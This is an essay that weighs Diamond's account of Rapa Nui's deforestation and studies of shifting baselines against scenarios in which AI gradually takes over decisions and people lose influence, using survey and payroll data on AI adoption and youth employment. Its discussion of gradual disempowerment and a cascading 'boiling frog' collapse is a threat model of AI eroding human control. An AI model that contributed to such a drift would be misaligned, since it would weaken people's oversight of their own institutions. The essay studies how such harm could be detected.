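# Whether premodern environmental collapses tell us if societies would notice slow harm from AI

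## What the comparison claims and what counts as noticing

Creeping normality is the process by which people come to accept a large change because it happens in small steps, hidden by ordinary variation. The American scientist Jared Diamond used the idea to explain how some premodern societies could ruin their land and not stop in time. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now expect a similar loss in modern institutions. Companies and governments would gradually hand work and decisions to AI systems, and people would have a little less control over their own affairs each year, but no single year would look alarming. The comparison is hard to assess because the old societies had no statistics agencies, scientific journals or newspapers, and because nobody can count autonomy as they can count trees.

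### How the last palm could fall

Rapa Nui, which Europeans named Easter Island, is a 64-square-mile island in the Pacific, more than 2,000 miles west of South America. Diamond (1995), in *Easter's End*, told its history as a warning. Pollen from the island's swamps shows that a forest with tall palms stood there when Polynesian settlers arrived. When the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen landed in 1722, he found grassland, without a tree or bush over ten feet high. According to Diamond, the islanders had cleared land for gardens, burned wood for fuel, and felled trunks for canoes and for moving their stone statues. He adds that rats, which had come in the settlers' canoes, gnawed the palm nuts. Some archaeologists now dispute large parts of this history and put more weight on the diseases and slave raids that Europeans brought.

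In *Collapse*, Diamond (2005) recounts that his students asked what the islander who cut down the last palm said while he was doing it. Diamond replied that the forest had probably disappeared gradually. Each year the islanders cleared a few trees while saplings grew back on abandoned gardens, so the change from the year before was almost undetectable. Only the oldest people could remember a much different island, and their children could not picture the tall forest they described. As the trees became fewer and smaller, they also became less useful. By the time somebody cut the last fruit-bearing palm, the species had long since lost its economic importance, and nobody would have noticed the loss of the last sapling.

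This is a conjecture, as Diamond signals with "I suspect." No islander left an account of what people thought about the trees. Diamond draws instead on his own experience in Montana's Big Hole Basin, where he spent two summers as a teenager, in 1953 and 1956. Snow lay on the mountaintops even in midsummer then, but when he returned in 1998, after 42 years, it was almost gone. Friends who had lived there all along were less aware of the loss because they compared each summer with the previous few. One man's memory of snow is thin evidence for a general fact about people, but it does show how people who live through a gradual change could notice it less than someone who has been away.

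Diamond also proposed that conflicts of interest contributed to the deforestation. In the 1995 article he supposed that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs, whose jobs depended on cutting trees, would have overridden any islander who warned of the danger. In The New York Review of Books in March 2004, he suggested that such conflicts may have been the most important reason for the deforestation, since a chief who stopped cutting trees for statues would have lost his position. Both explanations can be true, for different people or different centuries, but only the one about forgetting supports a comparison with unnoticed harm from AI, because people who override a warning have heard it.

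### Creeping normality and shifting baselines

Diamond took the phrase "creeping normalcy" from politicians and used it for slow trends that noisy fluctuations hide. His main modern example is global warming. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and the next four degrees cooler, while the average rises by a hundredth of a degree a year.

A rough calculation shows how well such swings can hide a trend. Suppose that summer temperatures in one place vary independently from year to year around their average, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the average rises by Diamond's 0.01 degree a year. A straight line fitted to *n* years of readings then has a slope with a standard error of about 2 × √(12/*n*³). The trend reaches two standard errors only after about 124 years, which is longer than anyone lives. Averaging readings from a hundred such places would cut the standard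 deviation to 0.2 degrees and the time needed to about 27 years, if the places varied independently. Neighbouring places share their weather, so the real gain is smaller. The calculation assumes no forgetting, so even an observer who remembered every summer perfectly would need about 124 years if they watched only one place.

The second term, a shifting baseline, is a standard of what is normal that moves because people forget the earlier state or never knew it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 how fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, extend the idea to the natural environment in general, where each new generation accepts as normal the conditions in which it grew up. Their review gathers field studies,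 mostly from fisheries, in which younger people report less decline than older people do.

Creeping normality concerns how gradually a change arrives, and a shifting baseline concerns what people compare it with. Either can occur without the other. If engineers flood a valley in a single year, everyone living nearby notices, but sixty years later their grandchildren think of the reservoir as simply the lake. The baseline has shifted even though the change was sudden. The observer with the perfect memory is the opposite case, in which the change is gradual but the baseline stays fixed. In Diamond's account of Rapa Nui, both occurred. Regrowth hid the trend from working adults, and as the old died, the islanders lost the standard by which they could have judged it.

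### An economy that grows while people decide less

AI-driven drift, the modern half of the comparison, is a slow change in which institutions serve people less well, or people steer them less, because AI systems take over work and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of it in which people may stay wealthy throughout. The paper starts from the current United States economy, where consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour about 60%. People decide most of what this economy produces through what they buy and the work they do.

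The numbers from here on are only illustrative. Output grows by 5% a year for twenty years, from 100 to 265. Firms let AI systems choose their suppliers, then their staff, then their investments, and AI systems come to do most of the work. Wages shrink, but dividends and state payments more than make up for it, so household spending rises from 70 to 106. People can buy about 50% more than before, but their share of all spending has dropped from 70% to 40%. Much of the rest goes on things like data centres that AI-run firms order for one another's use. In a typical year household spending rises by about 2% and the household share falls by about 1.5 percentage points, and a newspaper would probably give the growth more prominence.

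Drift of this kind might stop or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues propose a stronger hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, in which the drift could spread through the economy, culture and the state, with losses in each making the others worse, until people had permanently lost their influence. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different ending. In its "boiling frog" scenario, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Everyone would see that collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment need not include any event so visible. In both accounts, noticing helps only if people can still change course.

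### Four stages of noticing

"Noticing" covers several things that can happen separately. For example, a town bus that took 25 minutes from the station to the hospital ten years ago might now take 38. The journey has lengthened by an average of 6.5 seconds a month, while daily traffic changes it by several minutes either way.

For the town to notice, somebody must first record the change, which the ticket machines do by logging when each bus leaves and arrives. Somebody must then detect a trend by plotting ten years of logs. Next, somebody must explain the trend. Perhaps delivery vans now block the high street, or the operator has added four stops. Finally, people must widely agree that the change is real and bad. Passengers who wanted the four stops may think they are worth the 13 minutes.

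The town can fail at any of these points. The logs may sit unread for a decade, or a planner may find the trend and blame the wrong thing. Pollen in Rapa Nui's swamps recorded the forest's retreat as it happened, but nobody read that record until botanical studies that began in 1984. In the imagined economy above, national accounts would show households' falling share of spending, so at least part of the drift would easily pass the first stage. People might still not interpret the falling share as a loss of control.

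The last stage mixes a fact with a judgement, which causes trouble when the subject is AI. A person who knows which decisions she used to make herself, and is glad that an AI system makes them now, has noticed the change. Someone who is content because he has never known any other arrangement has a shifted baseline. Both would give the same answer in a survey about how satisfied they were.

Acting on a problem is a further step after noticing it. Our town may agree about the bus and still refuse to paint a bus lane, because shopkeepers want the parking. Diamond (2003) made a similar distinction in the lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, perceive it but not try to solve it, or try and not succeed. All four stages of noticing fall under perceiving. Diamond thought failure to try was perhaps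 the most common of these failures, and he traced much of it to clashes of interest in which a few organised winners face many scattered losers.

Writers on AI do not always separate noticing a harm from coordinating to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues ask, "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" Their immediate answer is that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make the change hard to resist. This answer is mostly about coordination, since people could fully understand the change and still fail to stop it. Jedlička (2026) also blurs the distinction, objecting in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Opposition does imply that somebody has noticed the harm, but people could also notice it without opposing it.

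### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. The people of the old collapses failed to notice that their environment was declining.
2. They failed because of a general human limit: people judge the present by the recent past they remember, and so miss slow change.
3. AI-driven drift would meet the same limit.
4. So AI-driven drift, too, may go unnoticed.

The conclusion is modest, since "may" means only that there is a real chance. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is needed to apply a lesson from a Polynesian island to a modern state. If the islanders missed the change for some reason peculiar to them, such as having no written records, we can learn little from their case about people who have such records. Premise 3 also applies only if the drift is slow, which is easy to overlook. Diamond thought that deforestation in early Tokugawa Japan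 spread so fast that its rulers, the shoguns, found it easier to recognise and forestall. If a shift in who runs the economy took five years, every adult would remember how things were before it, but if it took fifty, some might not.

People who read the old collapses as a fair warning accept all three premises. They see the islanders as ordinary people with memories like ours. Kasirzadeh's boiling frog analogy is close to this view, although she reaches it through systems analysis, the study of how linked parts of a society weaken or support one another.

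Those who expect modern societies to notice slow harm can accept premise 1, and even that each of us forgets. But they deny that a society with good instruments, meaning lasting ways to record and compare conditions, must be as forgetful as its members. They think premise 2 treats the effect of lacking records as a fact about human beings, and that premise 3 therefore fails too. Jedlička calls it implausible that societies would not actively reflect on their condition and on the changes under way. Even Diamond offers some support for this view. His 1995 article ends by saying that the one crucial difference between the islanders and ourselves is that they had no books and no histories of other doomed societies. Soga and Gaston call missing historical data arguably the fundamental driver of shifting baselines, though they concede that even very good evidence has not always persuaded people.

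The remaining position accepts the conclusion but not the argument for it. Its supporters need neither premise 1 nor premise 2, and they deny premise 3 as worded because they think the obstacle lies in the kind of thing being lost. People can count the trees in a forest, but they cannot directly count abstract goods they value, such as autonomy and the quality of institutions. Any instrument therefore has to track a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the good, and the proxy can look healthy while the good declines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest as much when they warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask a shift in economic power. If archaeologists proved that the people of Rapa Nui knew they were losing their forest, anyone who relies on the island as a warning about unnoticed harm would lose the best-known example. This last position would be unaffected, though its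 supporters would still have to make their case about measurement.

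## The case that the old collapses are a fair warning

On this view, the islanders made the ordinary mistake of judging the present by the recent past, and modern institutions do not prevent it because the people who run them make it too.

A statistics office keeps its old figures, but somebody has to decide which ones to look at. Imagine a health ministry that lets an AI system settle some of the appeals from patients who were denied treatment. Its annual report shows that humans decided 61% of appeals this year, compared with 63% last year. Fifteen years ago the share was 95%, and any official could find that figure in the archive in ten minutes. Nobody looks, because the staff who write the report joined when the share was already about 70%, which seems normal to them. The ministry has recorded the change without noticing it, for much the same reason that Diamond thought the islanders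 missed theirs.

Pauly's 1995 argument about fisheries scientists is the best support for this step, because they studied fish stocks for a living. Suppose that a stock falls by 30% during each of four successive careers, and that each scientist takes the stock of their early career as natural. No scientist has seen a loss of more than 30%, yet 76% of the fish are gone. All four could have measured the stock accurately and still have set a recovery target far too low. Pauly offered no survey to support his argument, and ten years later other researchers wrote that nobody had tested the idea quantitatively.

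### A boiling frog in 2040

The current account closest to Diamond's view is the "boiling frog" story by Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University. Her story is set in 2040. Companies have been deploying AI systems rapidly since the late 2020s, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Fabricated video and text have made rational public debate almost impossible. Both democracies and dictatorships use AI to watch their citizens. Criminals break into home networks through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and at first people take the break-ins for isolated incidents.

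Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. After years of exposure to fabricated information, people cannot agree on what has happened. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world might have survived any one of the earlier harms alone.

Kasirzadeh blames the unnoticed build-up of such harms on what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Those who assess social harms such as discrimination and those who assess catastrophic risks use different categories and methods, so nobody adds the harms together. Memory plays no part in this explanation. Some of the harms in her story would also be very hard to miss. If two jobs in five vanished in a dozen years, the losses would dominate politics. People in 2040 could know about every item on her list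 and overlook only how the items combine, which is a narrower failure than the one Diamond described.

Kasirzadeh's proposed remedy also fits poorly with the idea of a fixed human limit, because it makes sense only if monitoring can work. She wants a network of oversight bodies, each watching one sector and sharing its data with the others, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She does give one reason to think that the old collapses understate the danger. She answers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region quickly reaches the rest. This argument addresses how much damage a collapse would do but leaves open whether anyone would see it coming.

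Supporters of the view have to get their evidence about memory from studies of people who live with declining wildlife or a changing climate.

### What older fishers know and younger ones do not

In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. When asked to name once-abundant species and fishing sites that were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. Some old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Old fishers have had more chances at a record day, which must explain some of the difference, but probably not most of a gap that large.

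Other fisheries show a similar pattern. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* combined interviews with catch records and other data, and found that older fishers tended to see a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes Arraial do Cabo, in Brazil, where 73% of the older fishermen who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) regarded one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The town's fishermen had also changed what they fished for, and some of today's main catches are species that earlier fishermen ignored or used as bait. Diamond supposed that the palms had lost their importance in a similar way.

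These older fishers remembered the fish well, but the younger ones had never seen them. In a 2009 study of villagers' knowledge of birds, Papworth and colleagues distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people do not know about conditions before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people lose track of changes they lived through. Diamond's story of the palms depends on both personal amnesia in working adults and generational amnesia in their children.

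The evidence for the generational kind is stronger. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reports a later and larger study, which used online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the standard people used to judge the birds' numbers appeared to shift with each generation. Only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

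The questionnaires are also relevant to the last stage of noticing, when people agree that a change is bad. The researchers asked how important it was to conserve the three most threatened species on their list. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know about the decline and to support action against it. The cuckoo, the third species, did not show this pattern. Older people may care more about garden birds for other reasons, so the result for the sparrow and the pipit is only suggestive.

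*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on what managers took to be the current, maximum or target numbers of any species. The paper also calculated that any effect a larger sample might have revealed would have been too small to matter much in practice. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Pauly, because these managers are much closer to his fisheries scientists than villagers or fishers are. Perhaps the managers can consult counts made before they arrived. If so, good records can protect at least some professions from generational amnesia, and the claim that institutions simply inherit the limits of their members is too strong.

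### How quickly people get used to the weather

The best evidence that people forget quickly within a single lifetime comes from Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to pick out those about the weather. They compared each county's weekly temperature with its average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could check whether people who had been through several unusual winters still remarked on the next one.

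On the whole, people stopped posting more about unusual temperatures once those temperatures had recurred for several years. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than it used to be prompted extra posts at first, but these disappeared once a county had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. People seemed to get used to humid heat even faster, although that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues calculate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

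The weather still bothered people after they had stopped remarking on it. The researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that unusual cold and humid heat still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

If something changes by a steady amount each year, people who compare it with this kind of average of past years will perceive a change equal to the yearly change multiplied by the average age of those years. The perceived change does not grow over time. Suppose for simplicity that the years from two to eight years ago count equally, so their average age is five. In the imagined economy described earlier, households' share of spending falls by 1.5 percentage points a year, from 70% to 40% over twenty years. At the end, a person with this baseline would compare 40% with a remembered 47.5% and perceive a loss of 7.5 points, although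 the real loss was 30. She would have perceived the same 7.5-point loss ten years earlier.

Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline, which represents the temperatures people expect, to climate projections for a future with high emissions. Although temperatures in the United States rise a great deal over this century compared with a fixed period in the past, the average year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and 26% of years are cooler.

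These results concern what people talk about, which can differ from what they know. Somebody who no longer posts about a hot week may still remember, if asked, that summers used to be cooler. That could be why the bird questionnaires, which asked people directly about the past, found so little personal amnesia. Still, a public that never raises a subject puts little pressure on its government. Moore and colleagues did find a link between belief in climate change and recent temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after allowing for longer-term warming, but they call this an initial result. They also warn that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires than to changes in average temperature.

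The Americans in the study had thermometers, forecasts and long public records, but their sense of normal still shifted. Climate scientists, however, had used the same kind of records to detect the warming. The study therefore supports the fair-warning view much more strongly as a claim about the public than as a claim about whole societies.

### Whether AI-driven drift is too fast to forget

The fisheries in the Gulf of California declined over about sixty years, long enough for one generation to replace another. AI-driven drift may take much less time. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, most of the damage occurs between the late 2020s and 2040, and everyone over 33 in 2040 was already an adult in 2025. They would remember having a person read their job application, or arguing with a bank clerk who had the power to change her decision. If a society forgets only after the people who remember have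 died, it would not have time to forget in this scenario.

The baseline calculation gives this objection some support. If the households' share fell by the same 30 points in five years instead of twenty, most of the years in the baseline would come from before the change began, and a person using it would perceive a loss of about 25 points. If the fall took ten years, she would perceive a loss of 15 points. A moving baseline hides slow change far better than fast change, so anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years has little reason to worry about creeping normality, though they have plenty of other reasons to worry.

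Supporters of the view can reply that individuals forget fast enough to miss a drift that takes ten or twenty years. Americans stopped remarking on unusual cold within five years. However, nobody has shown that people get used to new arrangements at work or in government that quickly, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Few people write down a given week's temperature or have cause to recall it, but someone who loses the authority to approve loans may well remember the date.

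But much of the drift may reach people in smaller steps. For example, a bank might give a loan officer an AI system that recommends a decision on each application. In the first year she overrules it in one case out of five. Then her manager begins to ask for a written reason each time she does, and the rate falls to one in ten. Two years later she has thirty more files a week and mostly checks that the forms are complete. She didn't lose her authority on any particular day, and if asked, she might say that she still decides who gets a loan.

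A second reply is that a generation in a workplace is much shorter than a human generation. Suppose a tenth of the loan officers leave each year, veterans and newcomers are equally likely to go, and all replacements are new to the job. After five years 59% of the staff remember making decisions without the system, after ten years 35%, and after fifteen years 21%. The veterans who left are still alive, but they are no longer in the office when somebody asks how it used to work. Like the Brazilian beginners who thought the shark had always been rare, a newcomer who has only ever checked the system's recommendations has no earlier experience of her own to compare them with.

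The fishing studies support this reply more strongly than their small samples might suggest, because the researchers interviewed living witnesses. Old fishers in the Gulf of California could remember when large fish were common, but few young fishers appreciated that they ever had been. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues add that younger people's perceptions can change so far that they no longer believe stories of past abundance. A community can therefore forget while the people who remember are still alive, if the old do not tell the young or the young dismiss what they hear as exaggeration.

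This may not happen in every profession, since newcomers among the environmental managers judged numbers much as their experienced colleagues did. A bank might get the same result by recording how often its officers overruled the system and showing that record to new staff, but many banks would have little reason to do so.

On balance, the objection about pace narrows the comparison but does not defeat it. It rules out a whole society forgetting because its elders have died, at least when the drift takes no more than a couple of decades. The comparison still holds for occupations, which can lose a memory within ten or fifteen years while most of the people who hold it are still alive. Those people could still tell a parliament or a newspaper what they remember, which no islander could do for a later century.

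### From fish to institutions

All these studies deal with things that researchers can count or measure without relying on people's memories, so they can tell when a belief is mistaken. When beginners in Arraial do Cabo say that a shark is naturally rare, scientists can check this against other evidence about the fishery. But if young officials say that their ministry has always treated the public about as well as it does now, and retired officials say that it used to be much better, there may be no agreed record over time to show who is right. The young may have a shifted baseline, or the old may be remembering a decline that did not happen, and the two generations would disagree in the same way in either case.

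Memory can be unreliable even about birds. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, a researcher on the 2009 project warns that time can warp both individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. Monitoring sparrows means organising regular counts, but to monitor an institution, people would first have to agree on what to count.

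People also learn about institutions mostly secondhand, whereas fishers learn about the sea from their own catch. Most citizens rarely deal with a court or a planning office, and judge how well it works from news reports and friends' complaints. This might make their baseline weaker than a fisher's, because they have fewer experiences to compare, or more durable, because newspapers can reprint old promises. None of the studies tests either possibility.

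Unlike fish, the people affected can also complain. Clerks, translators and loan officers have unions and professional bodies that may protest before any outsider detects a trend. But some workers will be glad to be rid of difficult decisions, and a questionnaire about how things used to be would not distinguish them from colleagues who remember and object.

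## The case that modern societies would notice

Complaints from people whose work is changing are central to the argument that modern societies would notice slow harm from AI. On this view, only a few people need to remember how things were and see that something is wrong, provided they have records good enough to persuade the rest. An old man on Rapa Nui might have remembered taller palms, but he had little evidence to show a young man who doubted him.

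### People who interpret, organise and resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual harm treat people too much as onlookers. Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both describe feedback loops in which one loss makes the next more likely. Jedlička finds no loops in either account in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows the loss. He traces the omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates how society changes.

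Jedlička's first mechanism is interpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who wrongly think their bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička applies this to layoffs, where he thinks the real cause matters less than whom or what the public blames. A society could therefore react to AI well before anyone has proved that AI did harm. It could also react to harm that AI did not cause. For example, if a badly managed retailer closes half its shops and the staff blame AI, they may demand limits on it. In terms of the four stages of noticing, people can reach wide agreement without a correct explanation.

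People move from interpretation to mobilisation when they organise. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and the rules on AI that American screenwriters demanded in their 2023 contract dispute. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. But he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

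The cases are good evidence that people notice when a technology takes their income, as when a loom replaces a weaver. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift in which people may stay wealthy while they lose influence. A loan officer who now mostly checks forms, for example, still draws her salary. Jedlička also expects opposition from "AI-loyalists", who would defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. With two organised camps, a country might argue about AI constantly without ever agreeing on whether anything had gone wrong.

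His psychological mechanism is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom one sees as threatened. People who find an AI tutor or carer too controlling may rebel against it, though Jedlička thinks others will become attached to theirs. Reactance cannot explain how people notice a loss, because it starts only once they perceive the threat. The loan officer, for example, has no reason to rebel if she believes she still decides who gets a loan.

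He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. He uses this to argue against a uniform worldwide decline, but it may also support the view that societies would notice harm, more than he claims, because people could compare countries instead of years. If Spain let AI systems settle benefit claims and Portugal did not, a journalist could compare the two this month without having to remember how either used to be. The people of Rapa Nui had no neighbouring society to compare with their own. The comparison works only while some country holds back, and competition might push the slower ones to catch up.

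Jedlička accepts that societies might not notice early. He says events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that some harms become visible only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. This is a serious concession because Kulveit and colleagues worry about a loss that people could not reverse, and a revolt after, say, twenty years might come too late to prevent it.

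### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

The history of computing gives a less political reason for confidence. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve optimization problems whose goal and constraints are linear. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list, and the next answer was 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

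People often try a powerful new method on everything, soon see where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. Since around 1950, they have mostly used computers, which can only calculate, for problems they already wanted to solve. They still value things nobody can calculate, such as love and justice, though a pessimist in 1950 could have predicted that computers would lead people to neglect them. On this argument, people will find the limits of AI by the same trial and error.

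However, Dantzig knew what a meal looked like, and he would have had to drink the vinegar himself. If the algorithm had proposed a sensible menu slightly short of one vitamin, he might have eaten it for years. An official who buys a system to settle patients' appeals is not subject to its decisions, and most of them will look reasonable. Dantzig could also return to ordinary food the same evening, whereas no society has tried to take back its decisions from systems that do most of its work. Trial and error is a good way to catch gross mistakes in a tool that people can stop using, but people need records to catch small errors that accumulate.

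### What a record adds to a memory

Suppose a yearly survey scores some public good from 0 to 100. The true level falls by 1 point a year, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Comparing this year with last year is nearly useless, because the score would rise in about 47 years out of 100 despite the decline.

A straight line fitted to many readings does better. Call the yearly fall *b*, the standard deviation *σ* and the number of yearly readings *n*. As with the summer temperatures earlier, the standard error of the line's slope is about *σ*√(12/*n*³). Setting *b* equal to twice the standard error and solving for *n* gives

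*n* ≈ (2√12 · *σ*/*b*)^(2/3)

With a fall of 1 point and a standard deviation of 10, *n* is about 17. Someone who remembers only the last eight readings is looking back about as far as Moore and colleagues found people do when they judge the weather. Over eight readings, the true slope is only 0.65 times its standard error. Even if she remembered all eight exactly, a line fitted through them would have about a one in four chance of sloping upwards.

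| Yearly fall (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Yearly readings needed | Total fall by the last reading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 25 |

Tripling the variation roughly doubles the time it takes to detect a decline. If the decline is five times as fast, a statistics office taking yearly readings would catch it after 6 readings instead of 17, but by then the good would have lost 25 points instead of 16.

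A larger survey can shorten the wait if the readings vary because too few people were interviewed. Four times as many respondents would halve the sampling error, and the office would need about 11 readings instead of 17. More interviews would not help if the institution itself really does better in some years than others.

The calculation assumes that the decline is steady and the errors are independent. In practice one bad year often follows another. If each year's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, the wait would be roughly 24 readings. Even with independent errors, the fitted slope has only an even chance of passing two standard errors after 17 readings, and the office would need about 22 for a five-in-six chance. Two standard errors is also a low threshold, so an office that watched forty stable series would expect about two false alarms.

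So a record can show a decline that no one could detect from memory, which is a strong reply to the claim that a society must forget whatever its members forget. A record lets a society complete the first two stages of noticing, which are recording and detecting, provided that somebody asks the same question for seventeen years, somebody analyzes the answers, and AI has not weakened the survey itself.

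### The question the Census Bureau changed

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, has asked since October 2023 whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. At first the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", wording the bureau dropped after two years. Under that wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group in Washington.

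The trend was easy to find. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two joined lines to the series and estimated that adoption growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the turning point exploratory because its date came from the data rather than a prior theory. Firms' plans also gave some warning. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans.

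In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI used "in any business function", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. Joining the two series would show a rise of more than 7 points in two months. At Poleg's faster rate, real growth over those two months would have been less than 1 point, so nearly all of the jump probably came from the new wording. The bureau had a good reason for the change, since the old question missed firms that used AI for marketing or accounts, but it made comparison with earlier figures harder. Statisticians can repair such a break by asking the same firms both questions for a while.

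The new series is still short. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI varied between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 and stood at 19.8% on 3 May. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same survey. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described adoption as flatlining under the old question, because the share weighted by employment had recently slipped to 11% and use had fallen sharply at the largest businesses. Poleg's rising trend comes from counting each firm once, over a longer period. The choice of weights matters just as much under the new question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and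 colleagues, puts use at 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% with another survey, in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. All these figures could be right, and a politician could quote an official number either to play down the spread of AI or to exaggerate it.

The Census survey therefore meets the first two stages of noticing for the spread of AI, but it doesn't show whether that spread is harming anyone. It counts a firm as a user whether the firm drafts its advertisements with a chatbot or has an AI system choose its suppliers. The bureau has come closer to measuring who makes decisions with a supplement that covers 15 business functions, including finance and human resources, as well as changes to workflow. It would have to repeat those questions for years to show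 a drift.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Researchers have already detected one possible harm that few people would have noticed on their own. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

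The overall figures barely show this. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample. The gap among them comes from reduced hiring, with no sign that more of them are leaving their jobs. This makes it hard for the people affected to complain, because a graduate whose applications fail cannot tell whether an employer chose somebody else or never opened the position, and no union loses a member. Without the payroll data, Jedlička's mobilisation mechanism would probably work slowly here.

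With the data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues detected the pattern in less than three years. They first reported it in August 2025, when the gap on their current measure was 15%. They could compare exposed and less exposed occupations over the same months, in a very large sample, so they did not need seventeen annual readings. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the difference for young workers is about 18 percentage points, or five times its standard error.

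They have had much less success with the third stage, explaining the change. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which had begun to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and that allowing for this sensitivity changes their estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss an effect on office work.

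Other economists point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, find that the link with AI weakens a great deal once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same method as closely as they can to payroll data and find that the link remains. Frank and colleagues have shown that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Some of that decline was the end of a pandemic boom. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020 relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reverse the boom's gains, which leaves 17 to explain.

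Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample from 19 to a statistically insignificant 6. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' schooling, and employers may have responded to that. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

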